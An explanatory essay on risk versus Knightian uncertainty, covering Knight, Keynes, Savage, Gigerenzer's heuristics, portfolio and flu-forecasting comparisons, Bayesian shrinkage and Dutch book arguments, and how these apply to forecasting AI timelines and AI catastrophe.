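# Risk, uncertainty and the use of probabilities for unprecedented AI risk

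## What is the difference between risk and uncertainty, and where does AI fall?

Decision theorists distinguish risk from uncertainty. People face risk when they know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as a roulette player does. They face uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty, when they don't know the probabilities, or don't even know all the possible outcomes. Mathematicians developed the rules of probability largely by studying games of chance, and economists, statisticians and psychologists have argued for a century about how far those rules apply to wars, inventions and business ventures.

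The same argument now divides people who judge when AI will reach given capabilities and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist who studies how people decide with limited information, holds that probability calculation belongs to situations of risk and that simple rules often work better under uncertainty. The rationalists, a community of writers that grew up around the website LessWrong, hold that a careful thinker should assign an explicit probability even to an unprecedented event.

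### Knight's three kinds of probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) tried to explain why entrepreneurs earn a profit. He argued that profit comes from hazards that nobody can turn into a fixed cost. The possibility of loss is not enough to explain it, because a business can absorb any loss that occurs at a steady rate. Champagne producers, for example, know roughly what share of their bottles will burst and add the loss to the price. Fire insurance turns the possible loss of a building into a fixed premium by pooling many owners. To identify the hazards that produce profit, Knight sorted probability judgments by their source.

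A priori probability comes from calculation. Each face of a perfect die has one chance in six, and Knight thought it ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find that out. No general principle determines what share of a town's buildings will burn, so an insurer has to count past fires to get a statistical probability. Buildings also differ from one another in ways that throws of a die do not, so insurers keep dividing them into finer groups and then use judgment to adjust the rate for a particular building.

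With estimates, neither calculation nor counting can measure the probability. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works. He can measure some of the relevant factors and makes calculations, but his situation is so nearly unique that he cannot find enough similar cases to tabulate. In the following chapter, Knight reserved "risk" for probabilities that someone can measure in one of these two ways, and "uncertainty" for the rest.

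Knight insisted that people in the manufacturer's position do judge how likely they are to be right, and that their actions depend as much on that confidence as on how favourable the prospect looks. The judgment takes the form of a fraction, like the chance of rolling a six, and Knight did not conclude that people should or could do without it. But he denied that the fraction measures anything outside the person's head, and called it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of the objective probability that such a judgment is correct.

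Knight also admitted that the difference between counting and estimating is a matter of degree. Nothing is wholly unique, so any case can be put in a class if the standard of similarity is loose enough. One could ask what share of all factory extensions succeed, though Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on the answer. He took more seriously the idea of grouping one person's past judgments across all sorts of situations and asking how often that person was right. He thought a good deal of business relies on informal track records of this kind.

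John Maynard Keynes (1937) drew a similar line in *The General Theory of Employment*, in defence of his own economics. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather is moderately uncertain. The matters he had in mind were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. For these, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

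Keynes gave the same verdict on all his examples, though they differ in how much past evidence was available. Copper had a long record of prices, but that record might not be a guide to the price twenty years later. There was no record from which to predict the standing of wealth-owners in 1970. Keynes, too, thought that people must act despite not knowing, and that they behave as if they had made a proper calculation. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience warrants and that current prices and opinion correctly sum up future prospects, and they copy what others think. He expected beliefs with so little basis to change suddenly and violently.

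### Probability as a degree of belief

Other writers rejected the premise that a probability must be based on a class of cases. In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey disputed Keynes's earlier claim that most probabilities have no numerical value. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached a similar position a few years later. For both, a probability measures how strongly a particular person believes something, as shown by that person's choices. The American statistician Leonard Savage (1972) developed the idea most fully in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954.

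Savage started from a problem with the rival view, which allows probabilities only for repeatable events such as coin tosses. On that view, a single proposition, such as that a given country will go to war this year, either has no probability or has a probability of 1 if true and 0 if false. People then can't use probability to express how strongly the evidence supports the proposition, or to work out which of several actions looks most promising. Savage considered this a defect because people need to do both.

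We can assign a probability to a person's belief by having her choose between bets. Suppose a woman is offered two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if a particular war breaks out, and the second if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She prefers the urn bet if 50 of the balls are red, prefers the war bet if 2 are red, and has no preference if 12 are red. Her credence in the war, meaning her degree of belief expressed as a probability, is therefore 12%. This method doesn't depend on whether similar wars have happened before, so it works for any event she can describe clearly enough to bet on.

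Savage did not rely on a single comparison. He laid down seven postulates for preferences among acts, the simplest of which forbids a person to prefer one act to another, the other to a third, and the third to the first. Whoever satisfies the postulates chooses as though she had a probability P for each state of the world s and a utility U (a number for how much she values a consequence), and picked the act f with the highest expected utility:

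EU(f) = P(s₁) × U(f(s₁)) + P(s₂) × U(f(s₂)) + …

Savage's postulates make a person's beliefs and choices consistent with one another but not necessarily accurate, and Savage expected that two reasonable people with the same evidence might hold different probabilities. This narrows his disagreement with Knight considerably. Knight accepted that the manufacturer has a fraction in mind, and Savage did not claim that this fraction describes the world the way one in six describes a die. Knight even said that, for a single isolated decision, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. They still disagree about what to call the number, and the practical question is how much a decision should rely on a credence that no record supports. The rationalists also argue that someone whose credences break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose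 money.

### Small worlds

Savage illustrated his scheme with an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. Two states of the egg and three acts give six possible outcomes, which describe the whole problem. Savage gave no utilities, so suppose that each good egg in the finished omelet is worth 1 point, a ruined omelet is worth 0, and washing a saucer subtracts half a point. If p is the probability that the egg is rotten, the expected score is 6 − 6p for the bowl, 5.5 − p for the saucer, and 5 for throwing the egg away. The cook should use the bowl if p is below 10%, use the saucer if it is between 10% and 50%, and throw the egg away if it is higher.

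This is a small world, a decision problem for which someone has listed every possible state and consequence. In a large world, nobody has such a list. Savage recognized the objection that a person may not know the consequences of his acts. For example, the cook may not know whether one bad egg spoils six. Savage replied that the problem then has four states rather than two, because the egg may be good or bad and a bad egg may or may not spoil six. He believed this solution works in general.

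Savage wrote that a person who followed the proverb "look before you leap" to the end would have to choose one policy for the rest of his life, in full detail, against every possible course of events. He called this ridiculous, and said that nobody could plan even a picnic or play a game of chess that way. Gigerenzer uses the two examples to show where the theory stops applying: chess has fixed rules but far too many sequences of moves for anyone to search, while the list of things that may happen at a picnic has no end. Savage himself said only that both tasks exceed human powers, and he defended the theory as the right tool for problems that a person has cut down to a manageable size. He could give no general rule for making the cut, which he said was a matter of judgment and experience.

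The cut can also distort the probabilities. Savage imagined a man named Jones who is choosing a car and thinks of a convertible as a sure pleasure, although its value to him depends on whether he will get a long holiday somewhere warm. Let P(B) be Jones's real credence in an event B, and let h − g be the difference in value between a better prize h and a worse one g. Someone who treats the prizes as fixed and reads Jones's credence off his choices will then obtain

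Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where E is an expected value and the bar means "given that B happens". Q equals P only if B leaves the difference between the prizes unchanged. Say that Jones thinks the holiday as likely as not, and that the convertible is worth 3 units more than no car if he gets the holiday and 1 unit more if he does not. The average difference is 2, so Q is 0.5 × 3 / 2, or 75%, although his credence is 50%. Savage thought such errors unlikely in practice but admitted that he had no workable test for them. The formula breaks down badly for a bet on human extinction, because the prize would be worth nothing to anyone in the event that pays it.

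### Three things called uncertainty

People use the one word for at least three conditions, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The mildest form of uncertainty is an unknown frequency. Knight described a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each. The man knows what can happen and how, and lacks only the proportion. Knight conceded that if the man has to bet before drawing any balls, he must act as though the chances were equal. He learns more about the proportion with each ball he draws and puts back.

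An incomplete list of outcomes is harder to deal with. Knight mentioned occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that one could hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgment. Savage's repair does not work for these, because the cook can add states to his table only for questions he has thought to ask. He could add a row for "anything else" and give it a probability, but he could not fill in what each act would lead to in that row, so he could not calculate the acts' expected utilities and compare them.

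The remaining condition is a dispute over the causal mechanism. Two doctors may agree that a patient will either recover or die but disagree about whether the cause is an infection or a poison. Their probabilities differ because they place the patient in different classes, and a count of past recoveries cannot settle which class is right. More data of the same sort may not help either, since each doctor can fit the symptoms into his own explanation. A test would help if the two explanations predicted different results.

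Lack of precedent is different from uncertainty, because we can sometimes calculate the probability of an event that has never happened. For example, astronomers can calculate the chance that a newly discovered asteroid that nobody has seen hit a planet will hit the Earth, because gravity governs its path and they understand gravity very well. Their telescopes measure its position and speed only within a margin of error, so they calculate many orbits that fit the observations and check which ones hit the Earth. If, hypothetically, 30 of 10,000 equally plausible orbits do, the chance of impact is 0.3%. Further observations narrow the margin of error and raise or lower the estimate.

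The asteroid's impact probability is calculated from a mechanism and a measurement error, without counting past impacts by other bodies. Knight allowed for such a case. He wrote that it does not matter how unique an instance is if someone can calculate a real probability for it, though he thought this seldom happens in business.

### Two judgments about AI

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Nobody has seen a machine reach the higher levels that forecasters ask about, so in that sense the event is as unprecedented as the asteroid's impact. But researchers can measure related quantities along the way, such as scores on a fixed set of problems, the length of the tasks a system completes, and the computing power used to train it. A forecaster can fit a curve to past values, extend it, and check it against the next measurement.

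That makes a timeline a mixed case. The forecaster has only one history to work from, not a collection of similar ones to count as an insurer counts fires, and no law of motion guarantees that the curve will continue. Keynes's doubt about the price of copper applies here too, because even a good record of the past may stop being a guide to the future. People also disagree about whether the measured quantities add up to the capability in question, particularly when it is as broad as doing any job a person can do. The list of outcomes is at least short, since the system either reaches the stated level in some year or never does.

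AI catastrophe here means human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss caused by AI, though individual estimates define it differently. People informally call their probability of it P(doom), and published figures vary widely. There are no past cases, but as with the asteroid, that alone would not rule out a calculation. The larger problem is that researchers disagree about whether very capable systems would pursue aims that conflict with human interests, and whether people would notice and correct the fault in time. We have no equations for answering these questions, as we do for calculating an orbit, and nobody can list a set of equally plausible futures and count the ones that end badly.

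Smaller failures of AI systems provide evidence, but how people interpret it depends on the mechanism they already believe in. If engineers contain an incident, a person who expects control to fail will see it as an early sign of that failure, but someone who expects faults to surface while they are still small can cite it as a successful repair. The list of possible outcomes may also be incomplete, because a catastrophe might happen in a way that nobody has yet described.

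The two judgments are related, since a system cannot cause a catastrophe by means of an ability it lacks, but a forecaster could be right about the date and badly wrong about the danger. The consequences of error also differ. Knight thought that a sensible person seldom treats a gamble as wholly isolated, because luck in one case tends to offset luck in another over a lifetime. He made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune, or life, at stake. A forecaster who gets a date wrong can correct the next forecast, but extinction would leave no later cases to offset a mistake about the danger.

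## Why can simple rules beat optimization under uncertainty?

Savage thought that reducing a large world to a small one was a matter of judgment and experience. Gigerenzer thinks nobody can do this safely for most important decisions, because nobody can list everything that might happen. In a large world, he would judge a decision rule by its results, such as how accurately it predicts and how little time and information it needs. By that standard, a heuristic (a simple rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information) can do better than optimization (choosing the option that a model of outcomes and probabilities ranks best).

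### Where the axioms stop applying

Gigerenzer accepts Savage's theorem as a description of people whose preferences satisfy the postulates, but he denies that it shows how people should choose when they do not know the possible states and consequences. He equates Knight's risk with Savage's small worlds and holds that people need not follow the postulates outside them.

He adds that people often cannot check whether they obey the axioms. One axiom requires a person to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Checking this takes 45 comparisons for 10 websites, but on the order of 10¹⁸ for the roughly one billion websites that existed in 2016. Gigerenzer concludes that nobody can have a duty to meet such a standard. A defender of Savage could answer that a person needs to compare only the options that matter to the decision, which is how Savage expected people to use the theory.

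The practical argument for the axioms is that breaking them costs money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A might repeatedly pay a little for each exchange and end up where she started. Gigerenzer and two colleagues searched the literature for real cases of such people, whom economists call money pumps, and found none in more than 100 studies of circular preferences. They also found over 1,000 articles on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. Only four of those articles tested whether the reversals cost people money, and the reversals largely disappeared once people received financial feedback.

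Gigerenzer acknowledges that a lack of evidence for such costs does not prove there are none. The four articles even suggest that people correct their incoherence when it starts to cost them money. He has more direct evidence about accuracy from a study of 133 economists and their decisions about prostate cancer screening. The economists with more coherent beliefs did not hold more accurate ones. This does not contradict Savage, but it means we cannot use coherence as a substitute for testing accuracy.

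### How ignoring information can reduce error

Suppose a new café serves an average of 50 customers a day, with a standard deviation of 10, but the owner doesn't know this. She estimates the average by counting her customers for four days and taking the mean. Her brother ignores the counts and guesses 53.

The brother is off by 3 whatever happens on those four days, so his squared error is 9. The owner's method has no systematic error, because the results would centre on 50 if she repeated the four-day count many times, but any single count can miss by a lot. The variance of a mean is the variance of one observation divided by the number of observations, so her expected squared error is 100/4, or 25. Her brother's expected squared error is much smaller than hers, even though he used no evidence.

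If the owner keeps counting, the expected squared error of her mean falls to 100/11, or 9.1, after 11 days and 100/12, or 8.3, after 12, so her mean is better than her brother's guess from the twelfth day on. If he had guessed 60, his squared error would have been 100, and her mean would have been better from the second day on.

Statisticians write the general relation as

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

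Bias, the systematic deviation from the truth, is 3 for the brother and 0 for the owner. Variance, which measures how much an estimate changes from one random sample to another, is 0 for him and 25 for her. Noise is scatter that no method can predict. The café example leaves it out because both are estimating an average. If they were predicting the number of customers on a particular day, noise would add 100 to each error.

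A model with more adjustable parameters usually has less bias and more variance. It can match past data almost perfectly by fitting chance patterns in them, but then predict new data badly, which statisticians call overfitting. Heuristics avoid part of this problem by leaving out some predictors or fixing their weights in advance. This adds bias, but Gigerenzer argues that it often reduces variance by more.

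How much bias a rule adds depends on where people use it. Gigerenzer therefore calls a rule ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of its environment. For example, suppose we have four yes-or-no clues about which of two schools has more drop-outs, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it, so later clues can never outweigh an earlier one. Gigerenzer's take-the-best rule, which decides by the first clue on which the schools differ, will therefore pick the same school as a full weighted sum. It adds no bias compared with the sum, and we need to estimate only the order of the clues. Özgür Şimşek, a computer scientist who works with Gigerenzer, examined 51 real data sets. In half of them, at least 90% of the comparisons had this structure or another that made a one-clue rule agree with a weighted sum.

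Gigerenzer wants researchers to state each heuristic as an exact rule and compare it with the best competing models on data that none of them used. He often cites two tests of this kind, one from finance and one from epidemiology.

### Equal division against optimized portfolios

In 1952, the American economist Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor should divide her money if she cares only about the average return and its variance. She chooses the share of each asset so as to maximize

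expected return − (γ/2) × variance of return,

where γ measures how much she dislikes risk. To do this she needs the expected return and variance of every asset, and the covariance of every pair, which measures how far the two assets rise and fall together. For 25 assets that comes to 350 numbers, and she has to estimate them from past returns. The heuristic known as 1/N needs no estimates, because the investor just puts an equal share into each of the N assets. Gigerenzer likes to tell how Markowitz split his own retirement savings 50-50, a story that the economics blogger Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, traces back to its sources.

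DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 models, including Markowitz's own method and extensions meant to reduce the effect of estimation errors. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N across seven sets of monthly returns. They describe the procedure in an earlier draft, *1/N* (2006). For each model, they estimated the inputs from 120 months of returns, calculated the shares, and recorded how the portfolio did in the following month. They then moved the window forward by one month and repeated these steps to the end of the data.

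Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. These are the monthly ratios from the draft for three of the data sets:

| Assets | Markowitz's method with hindsight | Markowitz's method on new data | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
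| US shares grouped by company size and valuation, with four market factors | 0.54 | −0.003 | 0.18 |

With hindsight, the optimized portfolio of US sectors had twice the Sharpe ratio of an equally divided one. On new data, estimation errors lowered the ratio by more than that gain.

An example from the draft shows how small errors can do so much damage. Suppose two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. They are practically the same asset, and the correct shares are 50% each. If the investor estimates the first return as 9% instead, the formula puts 635% of her money into the first asset and −535% into the second, so she borrows the second asset and sells it to buy more of the first. Because the two almost always move together, the imaginary difference of one percentage point looks like a profit with hardly any risk.

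DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how many months of data, M, an investor would need before she could expect Markowitz's method to beat 1/N. The formula is simple if she already knows the variances and covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns. Markowitz's method is then better when

S*² − S² > N/M,

where S* is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and S is the ratio of the equal one. The left side is the gain from optimizing with perfect knowledge, and the right side is the cost of estimation. If, hypothetically, S* were 0.15 and S were 0.12, an investor with 25 assets would need about 3,100 months. For the full problem, with values that match the US stock market, they arrived at more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50, or roughly 250 and 500 years.

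This calculation assumes that returns follow the same distribution for all those centuries. The investor knows which assets exist and that a single fixed process generates their returns, and she lacks only the parameters of that process. She therefore faces only the mildest form of uncertainty, as in Knight's example of the urn. The result is strong evidence about how much small samples hurt performance, but it doesn't show how either method performs when something happens that nobody has listed as a possible outcome.

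DeMiguel and colleagues used 1/N as a benchmark rather than a recommendation to investors. They expected optimization to win when the record is long, the potential gain is large and there are few assets. The number of assets matters because each one adds parameters to estimate. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) treats this as a reason to hold fewer assets, although in theory a wider choice could only help. The better models in the 2006 comparison mostly ignored the estimated returns and used only the covariances, which investors can estimate more reliably.

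In reply, *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) blamed the poor results on the short rolling samples. Collins repeats its example from February 2009, during the financial crisis, when the average return over the previous 60 months was −5.66% on large US shares and around 3% on a major bond index. An investor who used those figures as her forecast would expect the riskier asset to lose money, so she would have no reason to hold any shares. When Kritzman and colleagues estimated returns from longer records, or assumed plausible ones, optimized portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones.

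Their objection is fair, because Markowitz never told investors to treat the last few years as a forecast. But it implies that good results come from the inputs rather than the optimization, since the optimized portfolio is only as good as somebody's judgment about which returns are plausible. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) similarly found that investors with modest forecasting ability gain a good deal from Markowitz's method, but Collins doubts that many investors have such ability.

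Later data have not settled the matter. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with returns up to 2023 and again found no model that beat 1/N on every data set and measure, although more models now beat it on at least one. For the shares grouped by size and valuation, Markowitz's method now had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 after trading costs, against 0.19 for equal division. It still lost on the same assets when measured by average return minus a penalty for risk. For US industries, its Sharpe ratio was 0.06, against 0.22 for equal division. Because the results are so uneven, a researcher can support either side by choosing the right data. Li, in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, argues for testing each strategy on many data sets because a few can give a biased picture.

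To use the rule, an investor must also decide what to count as an option. Collins asks whether N is two or five when an investor can buy two bonds and three stocks. Dividing her money equally between the two types of asset puts half of it into stocks, while dividing it equally among the five securities puts in 60%. Gigerenzer agrees that the size of N is an open question, along with when to rebalance and where the rule works.

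### Last week's figure against Google Flu Trends

Google's engineers built Flu Trends to estimate, from people's web searches, what share of US doctor visits were due to flu. They picked 45 search terms out of 50 million and fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007. Its estimates for the following year had a correlation of 0.97 with official figures. A high correlation is limited evidence of accuracy, because a constant error doesn't affect it. For example, forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, even though each forecast is 10 too low.

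In 2009 the model missed the swine flu, which broke out in spring and summer, when flu had been rare in earlier years. Google's engineers then increased the number of variables to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new version overestimated the share of doctor visits that were for flu in 100 out of 108 weeks, partly because people who had read about the flu searched for it without being ill. Google closed the service in 2015.

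*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, by Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues including Gigerenzer (2022), compared Google Flu Trends with a recency heuristic. The heuristic predicts that the share of doctor visits that are for flu this week will equal last week's share, as reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Across every week for which Flu Trends had published an estimate, from March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic missed by 0.20 percentage points on average and Flu Trends by 0.38. Gigerenzer's Behavioral Scientist article, *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, gives the average share of visits for flu as 1.8%, so predicting zero every week would have missed by an average of 1.8 points.

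Both methods estimated the current week's figure, not figures months ahead. The CDC publishes last week's figure on a Friday, so a user of the recency rule gets her estimate one day before the week ends. A regression with two parameters, which also used only last week's figure, was about as accurate as the recency rule. The main comparison used the CDC's final, revised reports. With the initial reports, which a forecaster would have had at the time, the average error was 0.27 points for the recency rule, 0.24 for the regression and 0.42 for Flu Trends. The recency rule still beats Google's model, but these results don't show that having no parameters is better than having two.

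Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argued that the rule succeeded because it adapts quickly, not because it is simple. Suppose the share of visits that are for flu jumps from 2% to 5% and stays there. A forecaster whose model has the old average built into it will be wrong by 3 points every week until she fixes the model, while one who repeats last week's figure will be wrong by 3 points only in the first week.

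One of the study's own results supports Castle. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried an equally simple rule, which was to predict the same figure as in the same week a year earlier. This rule missed the swine flu, and its average error was 0.73 points, nearly twice that of Flu Trends.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that the recency rule has zero variance because it has no free parameters. In the café example, that is true of the brother, who always says 53, but it would not be true of the owner if she used yesterday's count as her estimate of the average. Her estimate would change with each day's random variation and have a variance of 100, four times that of the four-day mean. Castle makes the same point about the flu rule, which adapts at once but doubles the variance of the forecast error. Repeating the latest figure therefore works well when the average jumps but poorly when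 it is stable. The 1/N investor does well because she ignores past returns and so cannot be misled by a small sample. Although a simple rule beats a complicated model in both tests, the tests support different explanations.

The recency rule also fails during steady growth. If infections double every week, a forecaster who repeats last week's number will predict half the true figure every time. Castle adds that beating Flu Trends does not make the rule the best forecast, because flu has seasonal patterns that a better model could use, and some search terms carry information. She denies that a large model has to overfit. If a researcher starts with 10,000 irrelevant variables and uses a test that has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly keeping each one, only one will remain on average.

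In another commentary, *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor welcomed the comparison with a simple rule but pointed out that it covered only one series and did not include the models epidemiologists use to describe how infections spread. The recency rule also produces a single number with no indication of how far off it might be, while a hospital deciding how many beds to keep free would need the probabilities of different outcomes. They also noted that the usual trade-off between bias and variance does not hold for all modern machine learning. Some neural networks have enough parameters to fit their training data exactly and still predict new data well, though Ben Taieb and Taylor knew of no studies of this effect in forecasting when they wrote.

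Other comparisons suggest that the flu result is not an isolated case. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe a rule managers use, which classifies customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for nine months. For an airline, the rule had an error rate of 23%, compared with 27% for a statistical model of purchases. For a clothing firm, the rule's error rate was 17% and the model's was 25%. The two were equally accurate for an online music shop. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite a review of 97 comparisons, in which the errors of complex forecasting models were on average 27% larger than those of simple ones.

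A study of economic forecasts, which they also cite, best fits the idea of ecological rationality. Economists did better than simple rules for stable quantities such as government spending, worse for volatile ones such as interest rates, and about equally well for economic growth. But Castle points to a large international forecasting competition that a highly complex model had recently won.

### The Bayesian reply

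A Bayesian starts from a prior, which is the credence she held before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and revises it in the light of that evidence. She would say that the café owner doesn't have to choose between her count and her brother's guess. Suppose the owner thinks that 53 is a reasonable starting point and that such guesses are typically off by about 3, so that her prior has a variance of 9. The mean of her four counts has a variance of 25. The best weight to put on the count is then

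9 / (9 + 25) = 9/34,

or about 26%, and the other 74% goes to the guess. If her four days averaged 45 customers, she would estimate 50.9. The expected squared error of this method is

(9/34)² × 25 + (25/34)² × 9 = 6.6,

which is lower than the brother's 9 and the owner's 25. On this view, her mistake was to put too much weight on a small sample, and throwing the sample away is a cruder correction than she needs.

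The brother's rule is a special case of the same formula. As the variance of the prior shrinks towards zero, so does the weight on the count, and in the limit the owner says 53 whatever she observes. A Bayesian with an infinitely strong prior would therefore use a fixed rule, while one with an infinitely vague prior would put all the weight on the count. Some blend of the two usually does better than either. A heuristic's success may therefore only show that the model it outperformed had too weak a prior, and it does not show that Bayesian reasoning fails under uncertainty.

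But the owner gets an expected squared error of 6.6 only if 9 is the right variance. With the weight fixed at 9/34, the blend beats both the guess and the count when the guess is off by between about 2 and 6.6 customers. If the guess is off by only 1, she would do better to copy her brother. If it is off by 10, the blend has an expected squared error of 56, more than twice that of the count alone.

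The portfolio study included a correction of this kind, a Bayesian method that pulls the estimated return of every asset towards a common value and uses the data to set how strongly. DeMiguel and colleagues found that it put between 31% and 66% of the weight on the common value, which was not enough to prevent extreme portfolios. Its Sharpe ratio was below that of 1/N in all but one of the data sets, and the difference in that one could easily have been chance. A Bayesian can fairly say that a stronger prior would have helped. Kritzman and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the recent averages with plausible returns. But an investor who uses a short sample to decide how far to trust that same sample may repeat its errors, and if she sets the strength of the prior herself, she needs some other basis for choosing it.

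The café owner could look at her brother's past guesses. If he had guessed the average for 20 other cafés and his squared errors averaged 9, she would have good grounds for her prior, and in Knight's terms she would have a statistical probability. If he had never guessed before, the 9 would be her own estimate of how reliable he is. A Bayesian would reply that she can't avoid making such an estimate, because copying her brother means treating his guess as certain to be right and ignoring him means treating it as worthless. Writing down a 9 at least lets other people see the assumption and dispute it. Gigerenzer would ask instead which rule has worked in similar places before, but answering that also requires a record.

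### The problem of events with no past cases

Every test described above scored its rules on repeated outcomes. The portfolio researchers used hundreds of months of returns, the flu study used more than 400 weeks of data, and the test of the customer rule used thousands of shoppers. Researchers can test forecasts of AI timelines in a similar way, by scoring a simple extrapolation and a more detailed model against the next measurement. They can't do this for an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases.

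The main argument for heuristics starts from a sample of past cases, so it doesn't apply when there are none. Markowitz's method did badly because investors had to estimate hundreds of numbers from a small sample. A person who builds a detailed model of how AI might cause a catastrophe has no sample to overfit, so she chooses the model's numbers by judgment. She may choose them badly, and a long chain of such numbers can look more precise than it is. But she can't use the formula for bias and variance to find out whether a simpler model would be closer to the truth. We could work out that the brother's guess was better only because we knew the true average was 50.

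The successful heuristics also don't carry over in any obvious way. To apply equal division to probabilities, a forecaster would have to list the possible outcomes and give each the same chance. She gets a 50% chance of catastrophe if her list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 75% if she splits catastrophe into misuse, war and loss of control. The investor has the same problem in choosing N, but can at least try several groupings and compare the returns.

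The recency rule predicts no human extinction this year because there was none last year. It has been right in every year of human history. It would have the same record if extinction were one year away, so we can't tell from its record whether extinction is that close. The scoring also treats all errors alike, although no number of correct forecasts would make up for missing an extinction.

Someone could instead pool many different unprecedented events, as Knight suggested grouping one person's judgments across all sorts of situations. For example, she could collect past warnings about new technologies, check how often they came true, and compare how well simple rules and detailed models do on them. This would give her a sample, but the results would depend on which warnings she counted as similar to the one about AI.

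Gigerenzer's approach also lets us choose a rule by reasoning about the structure of the environment. Castle could show without a record of past epidemics that repeating last week's figure works after a sudden jump and fails during exponential growth, because both follow from the way the numbers change. To do the same for an AI catastrophe, we would have to know whether the danger builds up gradually with visible failures along the way or arrives after a long period in which everything seems to work, but researchers who disagree about the danger disagree about this very question.

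## Why do rationalists put a number on events without precedent?

Rationalists think people should give a probability for AI catastrophe even if they have no tested rule for judging it. They argue that people whose credences break the rules of probability expose themselves to guaranteed losses, and that people will act as if the danger is large or small whether or not they name a figure. They add that a number is easier to criticize and revise than a phrase such as "a real possibility".

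### The betting argument

Suppose a woman's credence in an AI catastrophe this century is 10%, so she is willing to sell, for $0.10, a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. She also sells, for $0.80, a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't happen. A buyer who takes both pays her $0.90. Exactly one ticket will win, so she owes $1 and loses $0.10 whatever happens. If her prices added up to $1.10 instead, a trader could sell her both tickets, and she would again lose $0.10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

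A trader can similarly exploit people who break the other rules of probability. Suppose she would pay 0.2 for a ticket on a war started by AI, but would sell a ticket on a war with any cause for 0.15. A trader sells her the first ticket, buys the second and keeps 0.05. If AI starts a war, the payouts cancel out, and if a war has some other cause, she owes the trader 1. She loses at least 0.05 because she gave the narrower event a higher credence than the broader one that includes it.

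The argument rules out some combinations of credences, but it doesn't favour one number over another. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) gives an example from medicine. One person is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does. Another is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS but also gives a 1% chance that it doesn't. Only the first person is coherent, since the second person's credences add up to 100.9%. But if both buy tickets that pay 1 when a claim is true, at prices equal to their credences, the second person loses 0.009 on the pair, while the first can lose 0.99 on a single ticket. The South African government held a belief similar to the first person's, and researchers estimate that the resulting delay in treatment caused about 330,000 deaths.

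The argument also doesn't require anyone to quote prices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, the argument assumes a link between a person's degrees of belief and the odds at which she would bet, and it leaves open exactly what is wrong with facing a sure loss. The ticket seller could refuse to trade. She could also buy a catastrophe ticket only at 0.05 or less, sell one only at 0.3 or more, and set matching limits for the other ticket. Nobody could then combine bets to guarantee her a loss, even though she has no single price. If the catastrophe is human extinction, she would never have to pay out on a catastrophe ticket.

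However, people can lose from incoherence even when no trader exploits it. Suppose one ministry assumes a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and another assumes 20%, and both value avoiding it at $1 trillion. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth $10 billion to the first ministry and $20 billion to the second. The first turns down a measure that would do this for $12 billion, while the second buys an equally effective one for $18 billion. The government has paid $6 billion more than it needed to for the same protection, whatever the real probability is.

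### What incoherence has cost people

Gigerenzer replies that losses like these are hard to find in practice. He, Arkes and Hertwig found four studies of costly preference reversals, which also suggest that people soon learn to avoid them. In a typical reversal, a person prefers lottery ticket A to ticket B but values A at $3 and B at $5. She pays $5 for B, swaps it for A, and sells A for $3, so she ends up with no ticket and $2 less. In one experiment, people reversed their preferences 33% of the time at first and less than 5% of the time after nine rounds of such trading. In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.

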